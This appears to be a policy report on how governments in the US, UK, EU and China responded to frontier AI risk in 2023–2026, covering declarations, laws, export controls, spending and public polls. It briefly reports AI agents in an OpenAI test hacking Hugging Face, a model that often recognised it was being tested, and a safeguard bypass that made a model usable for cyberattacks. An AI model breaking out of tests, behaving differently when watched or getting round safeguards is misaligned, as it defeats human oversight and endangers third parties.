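The demands became stronger over the three years, while the description of the danger became milder. The word "catastrophic" disappeared, and the leaders did not mention extinction. They may have felt less need for such words because they could now cite actual break-ins. Moderate language probably also made it easier to collect signatures from Kazakhstan to Kenya.

The boldest word in the call is "mandatory", but the leaders put it in a list of things they wanted companies to do. Only public authorities can make testing mandatory, and the signatories were mostly presidents and prime ministers. They asked governments to develop common standards, share incident reports and help poorer countries get access to expertise. The request also required fairly little change from the eight EU members among the signatories, since European law already required developers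 of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents.

The larger weakness is the absence of major countries. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, pointed out that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. All six had signed at Bletchley in 2023. The list published on 21 September had 20 countries, including only 10 of the 28 Bletchley signatories. American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, so the signatories were largely asking for rules on companies that answer to other governments.

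The leaders had not mentioned recursive self-improvement (RSI), which campaigners thought was the main issue. Three days after the call, a group of organisations published AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urged governments to limit it. The Future of Life Institute's policy director replied to the leaders directly in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026).

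The leaders wrote that "to realise AI's potential, industry, governments and society must act now". An open letter from 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, has a sentence that begins almost the same way. One text probably borrowed from the other. The employees warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and they wanted the world to be able to pace development at the frontier. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, also spoke that autumn of "responsible pacing". The leaders named the pace of development as a danger but did not ask anyone to slow down.

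In September, Trump wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in ABC News, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). He had also called warnings of existential danger a "HOAX", but Andy Burnham, who had become British prime minister in July, said Trump acknowledged some risks from AI.

### The Paris call and the shrinking lists

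France, which had not signed in September, produced its own text on 9 November. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed it, along with ten companies and four civil-society groups, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google, Meta, Musk's xAI or any Chinese developer.

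The Paris signatories were more explicit than the September ones about what could go wrong. They named cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". (A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, so that outsiders can compare models.

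The signatories also promised "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This commitment is weaker than it sounds because it depends on each country's standards. Where demanding standards exist, it adds a public promise to a duty companies already have, but a company in a country without any could comply without changing anything.

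Eighty-six countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which committed them to almost nothing. Twenty were represented on the September call, and six signed in Paris. One explanation is that fewer governments join as the promises become more specific. If so, a long list of endorsements suggests that the text requires little, and the apparent worldwide agreement in New Delhi was mostly that AI should be good.

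But governments also compete to lead. France stayed off a Nordic list and seven weeks later endorsed a similar text that it had sponsored. Britain endorsed neither, and its prime minister was planning an agreement of his own at the time. Both documents also remained open for endorsement, so a missing name may only mean that a government was still reviewing the text. An absence is therefore weak evidence that a leader doesn't care. A signature is somewhat better evidence, but mainly of what a government is willing to be quoted as supporting. It doesn't show whether the leader considered the subject personally or left it to a diplomat.

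### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

Burnham's language changed quickly. On the eve of the General Assembly he told reporters that people who knew about AI had made him think again, but that he did not want to be a "doom-monger". *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he offered Britain as an "honest broker" between the EU, the US and China, and planned to assure Trump that Britain's approach would be measured. That month, after an Anthropic researcher resigned, the former Cabinet Office minister Darren Jones wrote to Burnham and Guterres to ask for a new multinational treaty, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

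On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI had reached a "tipping point" and could begin to do serious harm. His main worry was recursive self-improvement. He asked nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and said that controlling AI would be the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

He was drawing on a four-page letter from the directors of the AI Security Institute, which Sunak had founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) stressed how unsure they were, but believed that without a change of course AI could improve faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They argued that AI systems are doing more of the work of building their successors, which could speed up progress and leave less time to assess each new model, and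 that monitoring may be getting harder.

The letter gave figures for both parts. Anthropic had reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). When the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs, which makes its good behaviour harder to interpret. The institute had also found that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February it was doubling in under five months, and Woollacott (2026) reported in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the strongest models since then were improving faster still.

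In his 2023 speech, Sunak quoted outside experts and called loss of control unlikely, whereas Burnham quoted his own officials, who treated it as a possible result if nothing changed. Peters and Hogwood's finding that government bodies outlive the alarm that created them helps explain this change. Sunak's institute survived two changes of prime minister and a change of name, and it had the staff and the access to models to write such a letter.

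Burnham wants G20 leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit in November 2027. He described it in terms of four "guardrails" in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public are informed.
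3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third guardrails closely resemble what the leaders asked for in September and in Paris. The fourth is an aspiration that any government could endorse. The first is the most ambitious and the hardest to turn into a rule. De Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham, in a passage that Faisal quotes, that there was no known way to make a model reliably behave as its developers intend. If they are right, nobody can currently meet the first guardrail in full for the most capable models. A government that took it literally would have to hold such models back until researchers found a method, though a looser reading would let it sign without changing what it does.

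The compact still has aims but no draft. The institute was to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Burnham named recursive self-improvement as the danger, but none of his four guardrails would expressly limit it. He also did not say what would happen to a country or company that broke the agreement. At home, he could do little more than ask companies to be transparent, because the institute has no legal power to make them hand over their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) had pointed out this lack of power two weeks earlier in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

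Burnham showed more of the other signs of urgency than most leaders who have signed something. On the Saturday two days before his statement, he spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, though its task is to pursue AI's opportunities as well as to manage it safely. His government had also just put more money into testing frontier models and into cyber defence.

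It is hard to know how much of this was due to the letter. The week before, a cyberattack that Burnham said had used AI tools forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he found it "unbelievable" how quickly the salience of AI had grown since July. It also reports him saying that it was not "all doom", and that the world could not wait for the November 2027 summit to act.

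### Beijing and Washington

Burnham's plan has the advantage that the G20 includes the United States, China, India, Japan and France, all of which were missing in September. But the G20 works by consensus, so any of them can block the plan. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) likewise concluded that Britain needs the support of both Washington and Beijing.

On paper, Beijing is the easier of the two. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, launched in October 2023, called for ensuring that AI "always remains under human control", nearly word for word the principle Burnham proposed three years later. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that AI brought new risks as well as unprecedented opportunities. According to the state news agency Xinhua, he wanted systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI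 "safe, reliable and controllable". In Shanghai that July, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Xi repeated the proposal to Asian and Pacific leaders in November.

These texts show that loss of control is an acceptable subject at the top of the Chinese state, but they are less informative about what China would give up. Chinese leaders usually discuss safety together with every country's right to develop and with complaints about monopolies, which are partly aimed at American limits on chip exports. "Controllable" can also mean that the state controls the content AI systems produce for people. China has mostly signed the milder texts. It signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, but did not join the September call or the Paris call.

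Direct contact between the United States and China has produced one clear statement about human control. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their governments had held a first round of official talks on AI in Geneva that May. The promise is narrow, but both sides can want it regardless of who is ahead in AI.

Under Trump, US discussions with China about AI have been more about trade. When he met Xi in South Korea on 30 October 2025, the Chinese account of the meeting listed AI among several areas with good prospects for cooperation, alongside money laundering and infectious diseases. On 8 December Trump announced he had told Xi that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips, which are used to train and run AI models, to approved Chinese customers. The US government would take 25% of the proceeds. In February 2026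 both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

Trump has made winning the race with China a national priority, but his decision to sell it better chips suggests that commercial interests also shape American policy. Those interests might make a limited deal possible, or they might equally make any restraint on American companies unwelcome.

### The case for opportunity and rivalry

Leaders who talk mainly about opportunity have better arguments than Trump's post suggests, and Vance gave several in Paris. He said that heavy regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether they would benefit the public or the company. He also warned that authoritarian governments would use AI for surveillance and military power.

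Both sides accept the first argument. The September signatories began with AI's potential to improve lives, the Paris signatories with economic and scientific progress, and Burnham with healthcare and jobs. If AI leads to new treatments, a year's delay means more deaths, and a responsible leader has to count them. The two sides disagree about how much of the benefit to risk or postpone to avoid a disaster of unknown probability. Vance's suspicion of large companies is also reasonable, though it is a weaker objection to rules that apply only to the most capable models, which almost only large companies can afford to build.

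Rivalry is the more serious argument. If one country slows down alone, a less careful government or company may take the lead, and the world could end up both less free and less safe. This is a strong reason against unilateral restraint, but a much weaker one against an agreement that binds both sides and lets each check on the other, which is why the September leaders wanted a body that could "enable verification". Nobody has yet shown that inspectors could reliably verify limits on AI development, and a leader who doubts it has an honest reason to refuse, but that would be a reason to fund research on verification. Trump's claim that a clever president is enough does not depend on verification or on China, and it would rule out even a deal that the United States could check.

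Vance's impatience with "hand-wringing" was easier to defend in February 2025, when AI systems breaking out of tests and into other people's computers was mostly a forecast. Even in June 2026, Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor, focused on other worries. In the *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026* (2026), he rejected both ignoring AI and removing the guardrails completely, and proposed to back British technology companies while remembering whom progress should serve. The harms he listed for a world without guardrails were communities left behind, power in fewer hands and children less safe online, whereas Burnham warned five months later about machines that build themselves.

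## What governments have spent, built and made binding

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to hand over the results of their safety tests. No model then known had used that much computation. Biden relied on a Cold War law that lets a president demand information from industry. The order didn't require any company to stop or delay anything, but it went further than the promises made at Bletchley.

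The executive order lasted less than fifteen months. A president can rescind such orders at will, and Donald Trump rescinded this one on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in federal policy since then, from AI safety (such as getting AI to respect human values) to AI security (such as protecting AI from cyberattacks).

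Biden's Commerce Department set up the federal AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In June 2025 the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the office but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its staff still test models for dangers to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Lutnick also told them to assess foreign AI systems and resist foreign rules that he thought would burden American companies.

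### State laws and the attempts to override them

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so the binding rules have come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's law, SB 53, came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report certain safety incidents to the state and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies with annual revenue above $500 million, the law's threshold for a large developer. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators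 weakened the bill after the industry lobbied against it, removing safety and liability provisions among others.

The weakness showed within a year, when AI agents in an OpenAI test hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. SB 53 did not cover the incident, as Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Under the law, a loss of control generally must be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury. Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote both bills, called the gap a mistake.

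Meanwhile, Washington was trying to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a budget bill that would have blocked the enforcement of state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that part. In December Trump acted without Congress, ordering his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold money from them. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* criticised the order as a gift to industry lobbyists. The Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The Colorado law is about discrimination by algorithms, so the case has little to do with catastrophic risk, but a federal victory might discourage states from passing other kinds of AI law.

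In Congress, proposals for federal AI rules now come with provisions to override state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that would require large developers to publish safety plans, much as California does, and suspend state laws on AI development for three years. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A Senate draft from September would offer stronger federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government stop a release. Whether the Senate draft would leave Americans better protected depends mainly on whether the power to stop releases survives the negotiations.

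There are many other proposals. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) lists a bill by senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to have the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for loss of control. Another, by representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. None had enough support to pass. On the day the article appeared, several senators said Senate Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch.

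This roughly fits Kingdon's account of what happens when drafts exist but the political conditions for passing them are missing. The Congress elected in November 2026 may be keener on strict rules, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill will have to survive a presidential veto. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, which favours light regulation and welcomes the obstacle.

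### A voluntary order and a compulsory shutdown

The Trump administration did act on frontier AI in the summer of 2026, in two ways that are hard to reconcile.

Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other people in the industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed a weaker version on 2 June. The May draft had let the government examine a new model for up to 90 days before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order set the limit at 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

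Companies can also decline to take part. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing one. Officials use a secret test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones the scheme covers, so a model that is dangerous in some other way could fall outside it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The White House finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not tell what companies had agreed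 to.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called this the first time a government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

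The two sides disagree about why it happened. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyber weapon, and Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that other public models could find the same minor weaknesses in software. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those models. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the ban.

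The legal basis was also uncertain. The department had long advised companies that using software remotely over the internet was not an export, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. The department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restriction on 26 June and dropped the controls altogether on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. OpenAI had meanwhile released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at the government's request, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

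This was probably the strongest action that any government has taken against a frontier model, measured by its cost to the company. It shows that an administration that rejects regulation can act within days when it sees a threat. However, the administration was concerned about hacking by foreign powers and criminals, and nobody in the dispute was arguing about machines escaping human control. An emergency letter also sets no standard for other companies to follow, and officials can withdraw it as quickly as they issued it.

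### Britain's institute without a law

Britain has done almost the reverse, funding an institute well but not establishing it in statute. Rishi Sunak's government put an initial £100 million into the team that became the AI Security Institute. By 2025 the institute reported funding of £66 million a year and had more than 100 technical staff. This counts as real attention by Peters and Hogwood's criteria.

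Britain has been slower to legislate. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new Labour government promised to seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful models. Ministers expected to publish a bill within months. In early 2025 they held it back, reportedly in part to stay in step with the Trump administration. In June they delayed it again until at least 2026, planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Britain still had no such law when Andy Burnham gave his "tipping point" warning in November 2026.

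The institute's directors had just told Burnham, in the letter quoted by The Straits Times, that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham said that AI had assisted more cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. If both statements are right, the case for legal powers is considerably stronger than in 2024, when ministers first promised them.

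### The European Union's AI Act

The EU has the most demanding general law on frontier models. The AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. The developer of such a model has four main duties:

1. to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
2. to assess and reduce its systemic risks;
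3. to record serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
4. to protect the model and its hardware against attack.

These duties began in August 2025. A month earlier, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show that they comply. It names loss of control as one of the risks they must consider. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused, though the duties in the act still apply to it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and for the largest companies 3% would be billions.

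The Commission could not impose those fines until August 2026, and models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the act's rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and later still for AI built into products. It said the delay would cut burdens on European business. The proposal shows that European officials were responding to complaints about cost, but it is poor evidence that the EU was retreating on catastrophic risk, because it would not have changed the timetable for the most capable models.

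### China's binding rules

China regulated AI services earlier than the West and has issued more binding rules, but most of them address other dangers. Companies have had to register influential recommendation algorithms with the state since 2022, and rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023. The interim measures on generative AI of August 2023 require a company to pass a security assessment before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. Companies have also had to label AI-generated content since September 2025.

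The security assessment is a compulsory check before release, the kind that Trump's order ruled out and the leaders of the September call wanted. It mainly covers what the system will produce for users. Developers must keep out content that undermines state power or contradicts "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and protect personal data. The measures do not apply to research that a company keeps from the public, so a laboratory could train a very dangerous model without triggering them.

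Loss of control appears in official Chinese guidance, including a safety framework from September 2025, but the framework is not binding. A revised cybersecurity law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to better monitoring of AI risks but does not give developers detailed duties. The Chinese government evidently has the power to stop a company from releasing a model. Its record so far suggests that it would use that power quickly against political content, but provides much less evidence of how it would respond to a model that its developers could not control.

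### Money for safety and money for growth

Governments spend much more on developing AI than on studying its dangers, though a fairly clean comparison is possible only for Britain. In the June 2025 spending review, the Treasury set aside £2 billion over four years for the government's plan to expand AI. That is about £500 million a year, between seven and eight times the £66 million a year that the AI Security Institute was receiving.

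The American gap looks much wider. For 2024 Congress gave the federal AI Safety Institute up to $10 million, while the White House had requested about $1.9 billion for civilian AI research, some 190 times as much. That ratio overstates the difference, since part of the research money goes towards making AI more reliable, and other agencies also work on safety. The Congressional Research Service notes that the June 2026 order relies on existing budgets, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the new centre that is supposed to coordinate the repair of software flaws.

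The EU and China do not publish figures that would give a meaningful ratio of safety spending to other AI spending. The European Commission puts about €1 billion a year into AI through its research and digital programmes, and in 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund for very large computing centres. Its AI Office had more than 125 staff that year, but their work includes promoting European AI as well as enforcing the AI Act. In China, a state-backed fund for AI companies started in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), and there is no official total for safety spending.

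Such a ratio is a rough measure of urgency. Computing centres are expensive, and a few hundred experts can test many models for the price of one building, so even a very worried government might spend more on growth. A rule may also barely affect the ratio, because it can cost companies a great deal while costing the state almost nothing. Still, the American figure of $10 million is low in absolute terms, since it would not pay many people with the skills to test a frontier model.

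### The four signs compared

| | Speech | Leader's time | Money and staff | Binding rules with a cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Trump called warnings of existential danger a "hoax" | Trump and the House Speaker planned to summon AI company heads in September 2026 | Up to $10 million for the federal institute in 2024 | Three-week shutdown of two Anthropic models; laws in three states; no federal statute |
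| United Kingdom | Burnham warned of a "tipping point" | Burnham called company heads and will chair a Cabinet committee | £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff in 2025 | None specific to frontier models |
| European Union | Von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning and joined the September call | Von der Leyen attended Bletchley in 2023 | AI Office of over 125 staff, which also promotes AI | Testing and incident reporting, with fines of up to 3% of turnover |
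| China | Xi wants AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" | Xi led a Politburo session on AI in April 2025, mostly about development | No published figure for safety | Compulsory assessment before public release, mainly of content |

How much a leader talks about the danger is a poor guide to the last column. Trump talks about it least, but his government is the only one of these known to have forced a leading model off the market. Burnham has no law to enforce, although he talks about the danger most. The column on leaders' time is the least reliable because their diaries are mostly private.

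The rules in the table also differ from what happens in practice. A strict law can go unenforced for years because the regulator lacks staff or fears a fight with a large company. A law can also have effects beyond its text. SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation anyway and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September 2026 (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI policy well beyond the state.

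It is even harder to infer a government's motives from its laws. The Anthropic ban could reflect real alarm about hacking, a grudge against the company, or both. China's pre-release checks would look much the same whether officials feared dangerous AI or politically unwelcome opinions. The best test is whether a government treats similar dangers alike. If other models could do the same things as Anthropic's, the ban does badly on that test.

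### Would safety rules lose the race?

On 15 September 2026, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, gave the most common reason for holding back on regulation. He said AI companies could regulate themselves, but there could be no moratorium on development "because then we will lose our edge to China". But a moratorium is only one option. Most of the rules before Congress would let development continue, and they would affect the American lead in very different ways.

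Reporting incidents and publishing safety plans take some staff time and cause companies some embarrassment. Publication could in principle help a rival, but California lets companies black out trade secrets. American companies already have to do most of this in California and Europe, so a federal requirement would add little. Better protection against theft would preserve a country's lead, since a competitor who steals a model saves the cost of developing it.

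Testing before release costs more, because a company loses sales while it waits. But it can still use the model internally and train the next one, so delaying a release by 30 days sets its research back by much less than 30 days. The industry reasonably fought over 14, 30 or 90 days, since three months of lost sales could hurt a company that needs the income to pay for computers. The design of a control also matters. The Commerce Department's letter cut off Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warned that such controls could keep out the researchers needed to fix the problem and eventually threaten America's position as the leading AI power.

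A pause in training or a limit on recursive self-improvement is different because it slows development itself. Johnson is therefore right about the measures that campaigners against loss of control want most, at least when there is no agreement that each side can verify. He is much less convincing about testing and reporting, which most of the bills cover.

The administration has not consistently put the race first either. Its decision to let Nvidia sell better chips to China probably helped Chinese developers more than a month of safety tests at an American company would. The administration also took two of the most powerful American models off the market for almost three weeks. Both decisions may have been defensible, but they suggest that officials will accept some risk to America's lead for money or security.

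Britain and the EU have fewer frontier developers to protect, so their leaders worry more about investment and growth. The European rules apply to any company that sells in the EU, so they do not put a French developer at a disadvantage to an American one in that market. The rules could still lead companies to release products in Europe later, or not at all.

Dario Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes directly with Chinese developers. A few days before the Commerce Department's letter arrived, he argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if independent assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism. He may expect such a power to hurt his competitors more than Anthropic, but he is unlikely to have asked for it if he thought it would give China the lead.

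## Polls of the public and of political staff

Politicians who delay AI rules go against what most of their voters tell pollsters. In the summer of 2026, 68% of American adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. Even among Republicans, 58% answered "too little". But hardly any Americans name AI as the country's main problem, so a politician who ignores this majority may lose very few votes.

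### Concern since 2018

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford University, carried out one of the first detailed surveys. They questioned 2,000 American adults through the polling firm YouGov in June 2018 and published the results in January 2019. About four in ten supported the development of AI and two in ten opposed it, while 82% agreed that robots and AI needed careful management. When asked about machines that could do almost all economically useful work better than a typical person, 12% expected an extremely bad outcome, possibly human extinction. The 12% figure is more informative than the 82%, because few people would oppose careful management.

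In April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults. It estimated that 51% supported a pause on some AI research and 25% opposed one. But 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. People will evidently support a drastic measure without being very worried, at least when they only have to say so in a survey.

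Trends are easier to see when pollsters repeat the same questions. The figures below come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

| Pollster | Answer | Earlier readings | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
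| Pew | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| Annenberg | AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |

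Pew's figure rose 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, in the months after ChatGPT came out, and has stayed within two points since. The 2026 survey of 3,488 adults has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the small differences since 2023 may be noise. According to the full results from Pew Research Center (2026), the 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks. Pew shortened the question the following year, but the answers barely changed.

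The total stayed flat, but the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%.

Gallup found that concern dipped in 2025 and then returned to almost its 2023 level. Quinnipiac, which interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone, found a rise of 11 points in eleven months. Its comparison starts only in April 2025, so it doesn't show whether Americans are more worried than they were in ChatGPT's first year. Together, the polls suggest that concern rose sharply in 2023 and has probably risen again since 2025, without going far above the 2023 level.

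The levels differ mainly because the questions offered different answer choices. Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that. Quinnipiac offered only more harm or more good, so people in the middle had to pick one or decline to answer.

Annenberg surveyed 1,330 adults in the spring and 1,320 in the summer, with 1,241 people taking part both times. The small drop in pessimism was well within the margin of error. But the correlation between people's spring and summer answers was only 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Many people must have given a different answer four months later, either because they had changed their minds or because they had never had a firm opinion. Concern of this kind could shift quickly after an incident and shift back just as quickly.

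Experience with AI is related to opinions about it, but not in a simple way. About half of American adults do not use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Yet Quinnipiac found that people who felt they knew a great deal about AI were the most likely to be very concerned (50%), and those who felt they knew hardly anything were the least likely (31%). Perhaps people who like AI use it more and people who worry about it read more about it, but none of these surveys can show whether the experience or the opinion came first.

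### Which harms people fear most

Annenberg asked about AI's likely impact in 13 areas, seven in the spring and six in the summer. Americans were most pessimistic about privacy, where 69% expected a negative impact and 6% a positive one, followed by children's safety online (61% to 11%), jobs (58% to 12%) and the accuracy of online news (51% to 12%). Medical research was the only area where more people expected a positive impact (57%) than a negative one (16%).

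Fear of job losses has grown more consistently than any other concern about AI. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026 in Pew's surveys, from 73% to 79% in a year in Gallup's, and from 56% to 70% in Quinnipiac's. People worry less about their own jobs. Quinnipiac found that 30% of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21%, which is close to the 27% that Saad reported for technology in general. Annenberg found that 29% of all adults were worried about losing a job or having their hours cut because of AI. Since 30% of adults were not working, that is about 41% of those who were. This figure is probably higher than Quinnipiac's because Annenberg also asked about cuts in hours, which can happen long before a job disappears.

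People who expect AI to take other people's jobs but not their own have less reason to rank it above their grocery bills, which may help explain why many people are concerned about AI but few put it first.

Extinction is harder to rank because most pollsters leave it out. Annenberg's list of 13 areas did not include extinction or loss of control. The most direct evidence is a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey in which people chose the most likely cause of human extinction. Only 4% chose AI, fewer than chose any of the other four named threats, while 42% chose nuclear war. Still, about 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty.

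Those answers are now more than three years old, and loss of control is a broader fear than extinction. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* described an international poll in which the most common worries were job losses, loss of human control over advanced AI, and misuse. Many respondents brought up AI that "takes control". Pollsters who leave the subject off their lists are probably missing a worry that many people share.

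### Countries that are more hopeful

Americans and Italians were the most worried about AI in a Pew survey of 25 countries, with half of each more concerned than excited, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The figure was 16% in South Korea and 19% in India. These low figures do not necessarily mean enthusiasm, since people could also answer that they were equally concerned and excited. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* found that concern was more common than excitement across the 25 countries.

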